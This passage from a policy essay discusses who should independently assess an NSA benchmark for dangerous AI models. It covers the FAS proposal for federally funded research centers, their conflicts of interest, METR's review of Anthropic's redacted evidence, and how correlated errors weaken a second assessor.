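The Federation of American Scientists proposed outside assessors in October 2026 because the NSA both writes the benchmark's standard and judges the models. It wants to use federally funded research and development centers, which universities and nonprofits usually run for a government sponsor. It names four: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

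The process would have four steps:

1. The Defense Department designates qualified centers as assessors.
2. A developer submits a model, and a center carries out an assessment in its own secure facilities.
3. The center gives its findings to the government.
4. Federal officials with clearances make the final decision.

The proposal is not entirely clear about what the centers would assess in the second step. It describes them as assessors of the government's "evaluation standards," but also refers to the models they would assess. In the invented case of a 40 percent threshold, assessing the standard means asking whether 40 percent is the right threshold, while assessing a model means checking whether it scores above 40 percent. A center that assessed only the standard would miss a badly run test, and one that assessed only the model would have to accept the NSA's view of what is dangerous.

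A center that did both could correct a mistake described earlier, in which the NSA's testers got 35 percent from a model while the developer's engineers could have got 50. The center's staff could see the secret tasks, ask the engineers how to get the best performance from the model without revealing the tasks, and then run the test again.

The federation favors these centers mainly because they have no stake in the result. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. That removes the conflict of interest that Parliament disliked in Banbury. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the four centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

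Those contracts are also the plan's weakness. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department that runs the benchmark would choose and pay the people who check it. The NSA has long sponsored the Institute for Defense Analyses' center, which works on codes among other things. A center that disagreed with the NSA would be disagreeing with a customer. A center that assessed an Anthropic model would also be working for the department that declared the company a supply chain risk.

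The objection is serious, but the centers have some protection from pressure by their sponsors. Sponsors usually sign agreements of up to five years with them, so an official would find it hard to punish a single unwelcome finding. The centers also need a reputation for honest advice, because that is much of their value to sponsors. But the sponsor decides whether to renew the agreement, and an assessor who wants a renewal may soften a conclusion without being asked. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for the assessments separately, or by having them done at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, several of which already work with CAISI.

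The federation would leave the final decision with the agencies, as the government does in FedRAMP, its program for approving cloud computing services. There is a good case for this because officials, unlike a research center, answer to elected leaders. GCHQ also had the final say on the Huawei board, but the board published an annual report that anyone could compare with the government's decisions. If an American center sent its findings only to the NSA, officials could overrule it without anyone outside knowing they had disagreed.

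### METR and Anthropic's secrets

Some AI companies already let outsiders examine confidential evidence. METR, an independent research organization that evaluates AI models, has published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October 2026. It had already reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said on the same subject. For that review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some internal monitoring results and the questions from an internal survey on model use. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

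Readers therefore got METR's own conclusion but could not check all the evidence behind it. They have some reason to trust METR, because it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that this part of the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its complaints was that the survey was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the risk. The October assessment went ahead despite this disagreement.

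METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four AI companies, states that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A cleared assessor could publish a similar statement about classified evidence. This would tell readers whether the public part of a report was enough to support its conclusions, without revealing any secrets.

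The parallel has limits. Anthropic chose to give METR access and can withdraw it, but METR's researchers can then say so and keep criticizing the company. A cleared assessor who reveals classified information can go to prison, and one who annoys the agency sponsoring their clearance may lose access to the secrets the job requires.

### What would make an assessor credible

Whether an assessor's funding is secure matters more than who provides it. Huawei paid for all the center's work and went on paying after two critical reports, probably because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. A developer about to leave a market, or an agency embarrassed by a finding, would have less reason to continue the funding. A fixed multi-year budget would protect an assessor in both cases. The assessor's clearances need similar protection, such as a rule that the agency must give written reasons for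 withdrawing one and allow an appeal to someone outside the agency.

Before starting work, an assessor also needs an agreed right to publish any disagreement with the agency. The agency could remove facts that would expose a source, but not the conclusion. A statement such as "We think this model should have been designated as covered, and the NSA disagreed" reveals almost nothing about tradecraft. The assessor should also be able to publish its view that the NSA has exaggerated a danger.

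An assessor's disagreement is of little use without access to the evidence. An assessor who receives only the figure of 50 hours has to take it on trust, as a developer does. To challenge it, the assessor must read the reports behind it and find out, for example, whether it refers to one exceptional hacker or ten ordinary ones. The assessor also needs the model without its safeguards, the test records, and the developer's advice on getting good results.

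A second assessor can catch the first one's mistakes, but only if the two do not share sources of error. Suppose each wrongly clears a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will clear it 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose half of each assessor's mistakes come from an NSA baseline that both use. In 10 percent of cases, the baseline is wrong and both clear the model. In the remaining 90 percent, each makes a separate mistake about one time in nine, so both are wrong in about 1 percent of all cases. In total, both clear the dangerous model about 11 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as when their mistakes are unrelated.

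Two Pentagon centers working from the same NSA figure would therefore add less protection than two independent assessors. A better pair would be one Pentagon center and one civilian laboratory. Each would have its own testers and could read the original intelligence to work out its own baseline. The NSA would have to show its most sensitive reports to two groups instead of one, which increases the chance of a leak. It could limit that risk by asking for a second assessment only when a model scores close to the threshold, where a mistake in the baseline is most likely to change the verdict.
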